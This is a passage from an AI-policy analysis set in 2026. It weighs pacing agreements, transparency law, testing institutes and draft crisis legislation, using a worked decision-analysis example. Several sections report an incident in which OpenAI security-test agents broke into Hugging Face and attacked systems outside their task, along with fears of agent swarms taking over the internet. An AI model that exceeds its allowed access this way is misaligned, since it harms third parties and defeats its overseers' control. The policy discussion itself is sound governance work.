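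*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary pact that also calls for outside evaluators. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump described the pact as "morally binding".

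Pacing has the most to offer in a continued boom, when progress is fast and labs can afford delays, but the temptation to cheat is also strong. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' situation to a game in which both parties would gain by cooperating, yet each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Fortune (2026) reports that two labs paused training after a series of hacks by AI agents, but were wary of slowing so much that customers would leave for a rival.

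A small model shows how a crash changes the temptation. Suppose a lab earns *R* a year while everyone keeps the agreement, *T* in the year it cheats, and *P* a year once the agreement has collapsed, with *T* > *R* > *P*. If the lab values each year's earnings at *δ* times those of the year before, it gains by keeping the agreement when

*R*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*), which simplifies to *δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

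With *R* = 3, *T* = 5 and *P* = 1, the threshold is 0.5. A well-funded lab with a *δ* of 0.9 keeps its word, but a lab that sees a 60% chance of going bankrupt within a year has a *δ* of at most 0.4, so it cheats. This result depends on rivals noticing cheating within a year, which is why embedded evaluators matter so much to the plan.

Other effects of a crash also weaken pacing. A company that buys a failed lab may never have signed a pacing agreement. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers, and a crash that hurt American labs more would shrink that lead. But labs short of money might welcome an agreement that spares them all an expensive training run, and a few surviving labs could negotiate more easily than many. Pacing would therefore keep some value in a crash if AI progress continued, but if progress stalled there would be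 little left to slow.

Even in a boom, an agreement might not hold or might not be legal. Competitors that agree to limit what they produce risk breaking antitrust law, and Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that this could prevent a coordinated pause. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) list competition, profit and Trump's resistance among the obstacles. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it.

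### Laws and public institutions

Legislation could remove some of these weaknesses, because it binds a lab's rivals and its next owner. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, pacing, and a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors.

Transparency laws are less demanding. They require labs to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, as California's SB 53 has done since 2026. These laws are useful in a boom and perhaps more so in a crash, when labs that need to save money have a reason to quietly cut testing. They cost labs little, so a struggling industry could hardly blame them for its losses. Their weakness is the threshold at which they apply. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million a year, and a small company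 that bought a failed lab's models could fall below that threshold.

Congress could override state transparency laws in any scenario. In June 2026, a bipartisan draft bill proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, and would let Congress override the states only on ordinary matters such as content labels, or in the narrowest areas that a federal safety law already covers. Both also want to keep companies liable for the harm they cause, but liability would deter less in a crash because a company near bankruptcy has little left to lose in court.

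New federal law was hard to pass during the boom. News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reports that many legislators were alarmed about AI in September 2026, but the only step Congress could plausibly take before the midterm elections was a weak measure on electricity costs. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributes part of the deadlock to Trump's opposition to regulation. That opposition remained after the Democrats' victory in November.

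Public budgets fund government testing institutes, so a fall in AI share prices doesn't directly cut their funding, although a deep recession might. In a boom they struggle to match the labs' salaries. After a crash they could hire engineers the labs had laid off, and in a stall they could tell legislators whether progress had really stopped.

The American institute was in poor shape in late 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes it as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the White House had asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office, although the institute is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee had approved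 a bill in June to give the institute a basis in law and authorise its funding. Control by the government of the day may be a greater danger to a testing institute than a crash.

### Research, security and recruitment

Technical alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Its value depends on whether results arrive before models become dangerous, so time matters as much as money. Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models then were too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study. Current models show them, and Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

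A crash with a stall could provide that time without any agreement, but only if someone kept paying the researchers, many of whom work at labs that would be cutting costs. Some of the work on today's models would also no longer apply if the stall ended with a different kind of system. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) suggests that current models may be unusually easy to align because they learn from human writing. Outdated research is less of a worry in a crash with continued progress, since the systems would probably resemble current ones.

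A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its safeguards. In a boom, the weights are valuable enough for foreign governments to try to steal, and the labs can pay for protection. A crash could make theft easier, because companies would lay off security staff and administrators would sell a bankrupt lab's models. Rules on who may buy weights and how to store them during a bankruptcy would take little work to draft in advance. In a stall, a stolen model would matter less as competitors caught up.

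Recruitment takes years to produce results. A student who hears about AI safety in 2026 might do independent research in 2030, which could be too late in a continued boom. Forethought therefore rates student outreach much lower if AI systems take over AI research by the end of 2027 than if they do so in 2035 or 2045. It estimates that the effective altruism community, from which many safety groups draw staff and donors, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. Eight more years at that rate would make it two to six times as large. After a crash, experienced engineers would also be looking for work, though safety groups might not have the money to hire them.

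In the Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates about a one-in-five chance that AI will transform the world within five years. He calculates that a project that needs five years to take effect therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have had without that risk. A project that was twice as good as the alternatives would still be better after this discount.

### Data centres and international agreements

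In a continued boom, restrictions on data centres could slow the growth of compute and, later, AI progress, unless the labs built elsewhere. In either crash, the restrictions would mostly forbid construction that nobody could fund. They would matter again if investment returned, which is a reason to prefer permanent rules to a moratorium that expires during the slump.

International agreements are most needed in a boom, but they are also hardest to reach then because each government fears falling behind. According to the employees' statement, the technical tools needed to pace development across the whole frontier do not exist yet. Work on verification, such as ways to check how much compute a country is using, is therefore worth doing in all three scenarios. In a crash with a stall, governments would give up less by accepting limits, but they would also see less reason to negotiate. Small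 steps, such as a hotline for reporting AI incidents, can remain in place if the scenario changes. The White House took steps to set up such a hotline with China in September 2026, and Amodei welcomed the move.

The table gives an overall judgement of each kind of work, taking into account how much it could achieve and how likely it is to succeed.

| Intervention | Continued boom | Crash with continued progress | Crash with a stall |
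|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments and pacing agreements | High: fast progress to slow, and money to pay for delay | Low to medium: struggling labs cheat or change owners | Low: little left to slow |
| Transparency law | Medium: informs the public but doesn't stop a lab | Medium to high: exposes cuts to testing | Medium: fewer new models, but old ones still cause incidents |
| Government testing institutes | Medium to high: needed, but short of staff | Medium to high: can hire from the labs | Medium: can check whether progress has stopped |
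| Technical alignment research | High, if results arrive in time | High, if funding lasts | Medium: more time, but findings may date |
| Security of model weights | High: weights are a target for spies | High: layoffs and bankruptcy sales expose them | Low to medium: rivals catch up anyway |
| Recruitment of researchers | Low to medium: students may be too late | Medium: many candidates, few salaries | High, if funding lasts |
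| Restrictions on data centres | Medium to high: slow the growth of compute | Low: little construction to restrict | Low until construction resumes |
| International agreements | Medium: badly needed, hard to reach | Medium: rivalry continues with less money | Medium: cheaper to accept, less urgent |

### A worked example

A planner cannot decide how to spend a budget from ratings such as "medium to high". The example below uses invented numbers to show one way to do it. In it, the odds are 50% for a continued boom, 35% for a crash with continued progress and 15% for a crash with a stall. These odds are more pessimistic than the earlier rough estimate of 75%, 19% and 6%, and they make the choice close.

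The organisation can put its whole budget into one of three projects. It can support a pacing agreement among labs, campaign for crash legislation (safety rules attached to the laws a government passes in response to a crash), or build technical capacity in government by helping public bodies hire engineers and test models. Each payoff represents how much good a project would do in a given scenario.

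| Project | Boom (50%) | Crash, continued progress (35%) | Crash, stall (15%) | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing agreement | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5.70 | 5 |
| Crash legislation | 1 | 8 | 6 | 4.20 | 8 |
| Government capacity | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.85 | 3 |

The *expected value* is the average payoff, weighted by the probability of each scenario. For government capacity it is 0.5 × 6 + 0.35 × 6 + 0.15 × 5 = 5.85. The idea comes from seventeenth-century work on gambling. In the 1960s Howard Raiffa, Ronald Howard and others made it central to decision analysis, a method for breaking a hard choice into options, probabilities and payoffs.

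*Regret* is the gap between what a choice yields in a scenario and what the best choice for that scenario would have yielded. If the boom continues, government capacity yields 6 and the pacing agreement would have yielded 9, so the regret is 3. In the two crashes, the regrets for government capacity are 2 and 1. The *minimax regret* rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. It can be applied without estimating the odds of each scenario, which makes it attractive to people who distrust forecasts.

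Government capacity scores highest on both measures, but its lead in expected value is only 0.15 and depends on the odds. Let *b* be the chance of a boom, and keep the two crashes in the ratio 7 to 3. The pacing agreement is then worth 9*b* + 2.4(1 − *b*), and government capacity 6*b* + 5.7(1 − *b*). The two are equal when *b* is 3.3/6.3, or about 52%, and above that the pacing agreement is better. At the earlier estimate of 75%, the pacing agreement scores 7.38 and government capacity 5.94. Crash legislation is the best option only if the chance of a boom is below about 25%.

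A mixture of specialised bets can be worse than a single project that works tolerably in every scenario. If half the money buys half the payoff, splitting the budget equally between the two specialised bets yields 5 in a boom, 5.5 in a crash with continued progress and 3.5 in a crash with a stall. Government capacity yields more in all three. A better hedge is to put a sixth of the budget into the pacing agreement and the rest into government capacity. Compared with funding government capacity alone, this cuts the largest regret from 3 to 2.5 and lowers the expected value by only 0.025.

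### Paying for an option

The table treats the choice as final, although an organisation can change course when it learns more. Using the example of land that a developer cannot restore after building on it, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping a choice open has a value of its own when better information is coming. Economists call this *option value*.

For a safety organisation, the option that takes the fewest resources may be to draft a bill now and campaign for it only if a crash comes. Suppose the organisation supports the pacing agreement, puts 0.5 units into the draft in every scenario, and switches to the campaign if a crash comes. Because the campaign starts late, it yields 6 instead of 8 if AI progress continues, and 4 instead of 6 if progress stalls. After subtracting the 0.5 units for the draft, the plan yields 8.5, 5.5 and 3.5, with an expected value of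 6.70 and a largest regret of 2.5. Both figures are better than those for government capacity.

Compared with the pacing agreement alone, the draft adds 3 units in either crash and subtracts 0.5 whatever happens. It is worthwhile if the chance of a crash is above 0.5/3, or about 17%. The earlier estimate of 25% is above that threshold, but an optimist's 15% is not. The calculation assumes that the organisation recognises a crash in time and that its staff can do both jobs. People who are good at negotiating with labs may be poor at running a public campaign against them, and the draft soon loses its value if nobody updates it.

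### Testing the choice

RAND, an American research organisation, developed a more systematic way to test plans, called *robust decision making*. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set it out in a 2003 book on long-term policy. Analysts start with a plan, run it through thousands of combinations of assumptions, and look for what the failures have in common. Then they change the plan and test it again. They don't have to agree on the odds first, as analysts usually do before looking for the best plan. The US Bureau of Reclamation used the method in a 2012 study of water supplies from the Colorado River, where nobody could agree on the odds of future droughts.

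Suppose the organisation believes only that the chance of a boom is between 25% and 75%. Within that range, government capacity falls at most 1.4 units short of the best project, the pacing agreement at most 1.75, and crash legislation at most 4.75. Government capacity is the safest choice, but only by a small margin, so the organisation should examine the payoffs more closely.

Those payoffs are the weakest part of the method. If the pacing agreement were worth 9.3 in a boom instead of 9, its expected value would equal that of government capacity, and nobody can estimate the value of a pacing agreement that precisely. The figures for government capacity may also be too high. If White House control halved them, the expected value would fall to about 2.9, the lowest of the three. An organisation could respond by funding work on measures that officials cannot easily remove, such as a statutory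 duty to publish test results.

A stranger flaw of minimax regret is that adding a project the organisation would reject can change which of the others it chooses. Suppose a fourth project yields 12 in a boom and nothing otherwise. The organisation would reject it because its largest regret is 8. But it raises the best possible result in a boom, so the largest regret of government capacity rises from 3 to 6, while that of the pacing agreement stays at 5. The organisation would now choose the pacing agreement, although nothing about either project has changed. Planners who use the rule should compare only projects they could carry out.

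The example also leaves out diminishing returns, though the first lobbyist on a bill usually achieves more than the tenth. If payoffs grow with the square root of spending, half the budget produces about 71% of the full payoff, and an even split between the two specialised bets yields 7.1, 7.8 and 4.9 in the three scenarios. That beats government capacity in two scenarios and almost equals it in the third. Expected value is then highest when the pacing agreement and government capacity each get about two fifths of the money and crash legislation gets one fifth.

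This reasoning applies best to a large funder or to the field as a whole. A group of five people split among three projects may be too small to achieve anything in any of them. It would do better to choose one project that other groups are neglecting.

### Concentrating on the boom

Some people reject hedging because they think effort should go where the danger is greatest, which is probably a continued boom. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, as AI systems did more of the work of building their successors. That summer, in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, a swarm of agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. If he is even roughly right, preparations for a slump in 2028 could come too late to matter.

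To build this argument into the example, suppose the payoffs measure the share of the danger that each project removes, and that the danger in a boom is twice as great as in a crash with continued progress and four times as great as in a crash with a stall. This has the same effect as raising the probability of a boom from 50% to 70%, so the pacing agreement wins. But if the payoffs already reflect the size of the danger, this adjustment counts it twice.

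An organisation may be able to do less about a more dangerous scenario, so danger alone doesn't settle which scenario to prioritise. Forethought separates the probability of a scenario from *leverage*, the good that a given effort would do if the scenario came about. Its note compares dates at which AI systems might fully automate AI research. A continued boom resembles the early date, the end of 2027, while a crash with a stall is closer to the 2035 scenario, which allows for a brief period of failed hopes and scarce funding.

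Forethought accepts that if the date is early, the risk of AI systems seizing control is higher and fewer people are working on it. But it estimates that a future in which people stay in control would be worth 30% to 50% more in the 2035 scenario, mainly because power would be less likely to end up in a few hands. If the upper figure is right, cutting the risk by one percentage point in that scenario does as much good as cutting it by 1.5 points in the early one. Experienced researchers and officials who can start at once may well be able to reduce the risk at least 1.5 times as much in the early scenario, and should concentrate on it. Donors probably can't, because new projects need years to absorb tens of billions of dollars. The estimates are rough, but the difference between donors and researchers is plausible even if they are wrong.

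Ord distinguishes hedging against early danger from betting on it. Ord thinks governments hedge too little, while people who already work on AI risk may have drifted into betting. An organisation can check whether it has done so by adding up how much of its work would still be useful if nothing dramatic had happened by 2035. Those who favour an early focus reply that urgent work usually stays useful later. Researchers trained to study today's models can study later ones, whereas a project that matures in 2035 cannot help if the danger arrives in 2028.

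### Betting on the crash

Remmelt argues for the opposite bet. A crash would leave the labs short of money and their executives distracted, and journalists would turn against companies they used to admire. Campaigners could then win restrictions that they could not get in a boom. Remmelt prefers this opportunity to a *warning shot*, an AI accident serious enough to alarm the public, because an accident might kill people and would show that AI systems had already become powerful. The industry could also survive an accident by promising safer products.

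Events in 2026 partly support this. After the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing AI models to the pending FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The labs' leaders endorsed pacing a few weeks later. By the end of September, though, all this had produced only a one-page voluntary accord.

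A crash might create less of an opportunity than Remmelt expects. Commenters on the post pointed out that Google has ample money, that a larger company would probably buy a failed lab, and that people would keep using AI. One expected the outrage to come mainly from investors, who knew they were taking a risk. Remmelt also concedes that the public would ridicule warnings about powerful AI after a crash, so the restrictions that passed might cover copyright or working conditions but not the most dangerous research.

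In the worked example, with probabilities of 50%, 35% and 15%, the campaign's payoffs in the two crashes would have to be about 45% higher for it to match government capacity. With the earlier probabilities of 75%, 19% and 6%, they would have to be three and a half times as high for it to match the pacing agreement. A crash might increase campaigners' influence that much, but there has never been an AI crash with a large safety movement in place. Until there is better evidence, Remmelt's argument justifies funding a draft bill and a few people who know how to use it, while leaving most of the budget for work that doesn't depend on a crash.

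## Preparing policy proposals before a crisis

Most draft bills never become law, so an organisation that keeps one ready needs to know when legislators take up ideas from outside. The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). In the late 1970s he interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists in Washington about health and transport, to learn why governments act on some problems and ignore others just as serious.

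### How a policy window opens

In Kingdon's account, problems, proposals and politics develop separately, like three streams.

Governments live with many bad conditions that nobody treats as urgent. A condition becomes a *problem* when a statistic worsens, an existing programme visibly fails, or a disaster draws attention to it. *Proposals* come from specialists such as civil servants, academics and lobbyists, who may circulate an idea for years before anyone wants it. Most ideas are abandoned. Those that last look workable and affordable, and other specialists find them acceptable. *Politics* changes with elections, the public mood and the strength of interest groups.

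A policy window opens when a problem suddenly becomes urgent or when political change brings in people who want to act. Some windows are predictable, such as when a law is due to expire. An advocate, whom Kingdon calls a *policy entrepreneur*, then presents an existing proposal as the answer to the urgent problem to politicians who now have a reason to adopt it. The window closes when officials feel they have dealt with the matter, when attention moves on, or when nobody has a workable proposal. An advocate who starts drafting only after the window opens will often be too late.

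Political scientists now call these ideas the multiple streams framework. *Alive and Kicking at 40*, by Zohlnhöfer and Herweg, reports that literature reviews found 645 English-language articles that applied it between 2000 and 2022. Its central prediction is that a subject is more likely to reach the government's agenda if a window opens, the streams are ready and an advocate pushes it.

Most of the studies are case studies, so their number is weaker evidence than it seems. Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon’s Multiple Streams Approach*, described much of this work as isolated and hard to compare. A researcher who starts from a new law and works backwards will nearly always find an earlier draft, a crisis and a persistent advocate. To learn whether preparation helps, researchers would also have to count the drafts that were ready when a crisis came but still failed.

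Kingdon's framework explains how subjects reach the agenda, which is only the first stage of making a law. Howlett et al. (2016) argued that it must be revised to explain the later stages. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg describe one such revision, which adds a second round of persuasion. Once an advocate has convinced a minister or legislator, that politician must build a majority by making concessions, combining the bill with others or getting around opponents. The advocate therefore needs a proposal that still works after the politician has conceded parts of it.

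### What earlier crises produced

Chatham House, a policy institute in London, applied similar ideas to international AI rules in March 2026. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026) argues that binding agreements are close to impossible in normal times because the United States and China each want to win, other countries want access to the technology, and regulators cannot match the companies' resources. A crisis could change this by leaving less time for decisions and weakening those who would otherwise block them. The paper compares three past crises to see when this happens.

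In 2008, banks failed in all the major economies at once, and officials understood how the losses spread. Central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and powers to respond. The reforms that followed included stricter international rules on bank capital and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators. Poorer countries had little say in these reforms, though the crisis had hurt them too.

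In May 2017, WannaCry, a program that locked computer files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no institution had authority over the problem.

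COVID-19 did far more damage, with an estimated 19 to 36 million excess deaths, yet governments built few lasting systems for handling the next pandemic. They argued about where the virus came from, expert advice became a partisan issue, and the World Health Organization had no enforcement powers.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis needs more than scale to produce lasting rules. It is most likely to do so if it harms the major powers about equally, its cause is clear, suitable institutions already exist, and someone has accepted authority to act fast. They derived these conditions from the three cases, which partly explains the fit, so the conditions are more useful as a checklist than as a forecast. An AI crash would probably meet only some of them. Finance ministries could respond, but American shareholders and lenders would bear most of the losses, which makes an American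 law more likely than a treaty.

The paper's first recommendation is to keep international agreements "off the shelf". Governments would settle the core duties and wording in advance, and draft separate modules that they could add or drop to suit the crisis. The model is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigeration. An American-led draft had been ready for years before enough governments supported it. The example is a good argument for drafting early, but it offers little support for waiting for a crisis, because no sudden disaster preceded the deal.

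Wilkinson and colleagues also want governments to give their AI safety institutes a formal, funded role in emergencies and to define in advance the conditions that activate emergency powers. Courts should be able to review how officials use those powers. Labs should build ways to shut their systems down. Countries should set up hotlines, investigate incidents jointly and practise with simulated crises. Most of this is work for governments and companies, but a safety organisation can write draft text, introduce experts to officials and run exercises.

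### How outsiders get heard

A draft policy proposal is of little use if the people writing the law don't know its authors. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, an online essay by gabsherm, starts from the hypothesis that advocates would have more influence after an AI crisis if they prepared proposals and built relationships beforehand, and gives three American examples.

Congress passed the Troubled Asset Relief Program in 2008, within weeks of the worst bank failures. Treasury staff had sketched a rescue in a memo that April, and in September they wrote the three-page proposal that became the program's starting point. Only the memo was written months before the crisis, although gabsherm dates the proposal to that time.

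The second example is a 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. It drew on more than 80 recommendations that the Cyberspace Solarium Commission had published nine months before the SolarWinds hack of American government agencies became public. According to gabsherm, the government carried out about 80% of the recommendations over the next five years. The third example is the PATRIOT Act, which turned shelved surveillance proposals into law within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

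As gabsherm acknowledges, all three proposals came from people inside government or close to it. They are therefore good evidence that existing drafts shape crisis laws, but weak evidence that an advocacy group can supply those drafts. Congress created the Solarium Commission, and the serving legislators who led it could sponsor its recommendations, so an outside group could have influenced the law by providing the commission with staff or evidence. Such a group would also have had more time than the word "window" implies, since the law passed about 15 months after the hack became public.

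The essay recommends getting to know the legislative staff who draft bills, becoming a familiar source for committee chairs, and circulating a short proposal and a clear description of the problem before a crisis. AI companies have a long head start, with more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists working on AI. The essay is the first in a series, and gabsherm left detailed case studies for later instalments.

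The LessWrong forum essay *you yes you need a february 2020 checklist for ai policy* covers what to do on the day a crisis hits. It reports that when people in AI policy were asked how they would respond if AI suddenly became the country's most important issue, a typical answer was to fly to Washington and talk to everyone they knew. The essay recommends a detailed task list for each of the one to three most likely crises, updated twice a year. Some readers reported that planning this way had helped them respond to the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident in July 2026. This evidence is only anecdotal, but it comes from a real AI incident.

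### Keeping a proposal ready

The table turns this advice into a routine for one short bill. The staff times are rough estimates.

| Step | Main choice | Staff time in the first year | How neglect shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the problem | A specific failure or a general danger | 3 weeks | After an event, officials describe it in an opponent's terms |
| Write the legal text | A complete bill or a short core with optional parts | 8 weeks, plus a lawyer's fees | A legislator asks for wording and waits weeks |
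| Cost it | Public money or fees on labs | 4 weeks | The only estimate in the debate comes from opponents |
| Find sponsors in both parties | Enthusiasts or committee leaders | 12 weeks | The bill loses its only champion in an election |
| Arrange who speaks | The organisation's own staff or independent witnesses | 4 weeks | Allied groups make conflicting demands on the same day |
| Rehearse | Friendly colleagues or sceptical outsiders | 4 weeks | Nobody knows who can approve a statement on a Sunday |
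| Revise | Fixed dates or only after major events | 6 weeks | The text gives duties to an agency that has since closed |

The total is 41 weeks, nearly a full-time job. In later years the first three steps are mostly done, and the other four take 26 weeks.

Suppose the bill requires labs to report within 72 hours any incident in which an AI system breaks out of its limits, and to preserve the records. Its supporters could define the problem as dangerous AI or, more specifically, as companies' ability to keep such incidents secret. A sceptical legislator has to accept less to support the specific version. It also matches a concern that Senator Andy Kim raised at a hearing on AI agents on 30 September. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes his worry that nobody knows how many incidents there are, because many may never become public.

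The legal text has to specify which companies the bill covers, which agency receives the reports, what the penalties are and whether state laws still apply. Defining an incident is harder. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill of July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario". *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) summarises the definition as a risky action by a model that its developer did not intend. Developers don't intend ordinary software faults either, so the definition would depend heavily on how "risky" is interpreted. Lawyers can test such wording on past incidents before a crisis, but would have almost no time to do so in the week after a disaster.

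Suppose an office of 40 people handles the reports, at $250,000 a year per person including overheads. It would cost $10 million a year, or $1 million per lab if split equally among ten labs. If a crash left only four labs, each would owe $2.5 million when it could least afford it. A bill meant to survive a crash should therefore let the office draw on public money.

Sponsors in both parties matter more than usual in a divided government. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, but overriding a veto from President Trump takes two thirds of each. Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the September hearing, will have to hand his subcommittee to a Democrat in January. Sponsors also want something in return. The June draft on overriding state AI laws came from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, and Roll Call reported that a safety group complained it did too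 little about the dangers of advanced AI. Before such negotiations, an organisation should decide which concessions would leave it worse off than having no law.

The September hearing is a good model for choosing speakers. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, reported that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a security test and that roughly 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Paul Ohm, a law professor, explained where existing law was unclear. Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos described an AI-assisted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, which failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. A threat to a town's water supply is easy to picture, even for legislators who find AI agents abstract.

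In a rehearsal, staff might learn on a Friday that AI agents have shut down a regional hospital network. By Monday morning, they would have to send both sponsors a two-page brief and the current text, and have a witness ready to travel. Someone should play a hostile senator. The first exercise will probably reveal small problems, such as an out-of-date phone list, that take an hour to fix in advance but could waste a day in a crisis.

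Revising the bill twice a year is enough to catch most changes in agencies, committees and technology. At each revision, the organisation should also ask whether it would start the project today, and drop the bill if not.

### Crashes, accidents and elections as openings

A financial crash puts finance ministries, central banks and banking committees in charge. This favours proposals they see as their business, such as disclosure of AI companies' debts, conditions on public aid, or rules on who may buy a bankrupt lab's models. Policy researchers at Vanderbilt University have already written an agenda for such a crash. Requirements that add costs for struggling companies do badly, because legislators will fear making the losses worse. Reform can also take years to follow a crash. A commenter on the checklist essay points out that about three and a half years passed between the crash of 1929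 and the New Deal.

An AI accident makes proposals for controlling AI more likely to succeed, including incident reports, outside testing, shutdown powers and liability. At the September hearing, Hawley suggested that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause. Ohm urged legislators to consider strict liability for AI agents that kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove intent or carelessness.

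But people can draw different lessons from an accident. Senators Gary Peters and Joni Ernst worried at the same hearing that China would not slow down if America did. Ruben Gallego doubted that a government which tightly restricts the internet would let AI agents operate freely. Other politicians may see only a security problem. One commenter on the checklist essay expects that a wave of AI-assisted hacking would lead people to demand a ban on openly downloadable models. Such a ban would not address the risk of a lab losing control of its own systems. Advocates need to have answers to both reactions ready from the first day.

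An election changes the politics even when no problem has worsened. Its date is known, and the opening for new policy can last until the next campaign, which leaves time for hearings and budgets. Elections therefore suit proposals such as permanent funding for a testing institute, and anything the winners promised. In November 2026, those promises were mostly about data centres.

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, predicted before the vote that the real opening would come in 2027. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Leicht said that politicians did not yet know what to ask for, but would study the polling and decide that they could not face another election without acting on AI. Leicht thought that a rise of one percentage point in unemployment, or one story about 20,000 jobs lost to AI, could set off a political reaction. Such a shock would favour wage support and hiring subsidies.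 Safety advocates would have little to add to those, except perhaps a duty on labs to share data about how customers use their models.

Legislators could take up the reporting bill after an accident, when it would answer an obvious question, after a crash, when they could attach it to financial aid, or after an election, when it could pass as an ordinary bill. Shutdown powers would be much harder to pass without an accident, so an organisation that can keep only one draft bill up to date should probably choose the reporting bill.

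### The test of late 2026

Events in the summer and autumn of 2026 tested several objections to this kind of preparation. An accident had alarmed legislators while share prices were near record highs, and draft proposals were available.

Prepared proposals can go stale. If each half-year brings a one-in-five chance that events make a draft unusable, an untouched draft has only a 41% chance of surviving two years. The June draft on state laws became dated faster than that, because it predated the July incident, which changed what many legislators wanted. Yet the AI Kill Switch Act appeared within days of OpenAI's disclosure. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes a simple bill that requires developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow or stop them, and lets the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so after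 consulting two other officials. A short proposal built around one power goes out of date more slowly than a long one full of thresholds and agency names.

A second objection, that haste makes bad law, is harder to answer. Preparation reduces drafting errors, but it can also help a bad idea pass. The PATRIOT Act became law 45 days after the September 11 attacks, and its surveillance powers were ready because they had been proposed before, when legislators did not want them. Congress set many of those powers to expire at the end of 2005, then made most of them permanent in 2006. An expiry date means legislators must vote again to keep a power, but they may not review it carefully. Hearings before a crisis and review by the courts are better protection, and a shutdown power needs both because an official could misuse it against a company the government dislikes.

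In 2026, though, Congress was slow. Senators of both parties did not demand information from OpenAI until September, about seven weeks after the incident became public (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*, 2026). Some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay the autumn recess until legislators had passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026). By 16 September, the window to act before the midterms was "essentially shut", according to Everett and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026).

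In Kingdon's terms, the problem was urgent and proposals existed, but political conditions were unfavorable because the president opposed regulation and the election was weeks away. This counts against gabsherm's view that the proposals exist and only the positioning is missing. Better-connected advocates might have won a vote or two, but they would still have faced the same president and election date.

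The remaining objection is that waiting for a crisis wastes the openings a boom provides. California passed its transparency law, SB 53, in 2025, during a boom and without a disaster, although Congress passed no federal law while the boom lasted, even after an alarming accident. Ordinary legislative work can also produce evidence that a crisis campaign needs. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) warns that windows can close before workable solutions have enough evidence behind them, and a state law that has been in force for two years can provide some. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments need years to build the capacity to govern very powerful AI, so they cannot wait until such AI exists.

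An organisation should try to pass its bill now and, in case it fails, keep the text ready for a crisis. Both efforts require most of the same work, including defining terms, estimating costs and finding sponsors. Pushing early carries some risk, because a heavy defeat can make a proposal look hopeless and tired sponsors may not try again. But a proposal that hasn't been debated in public will first face its strongest critics during a crisis.

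The next fixed date is in early January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse and the new Congress begins. Unless the AI Kill Switch Act passes before then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and new committee chairs will be deciding which bills to hear first. An advocate with a revised text should contact their staff in December.

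## Writing safety provisions into crash legislation

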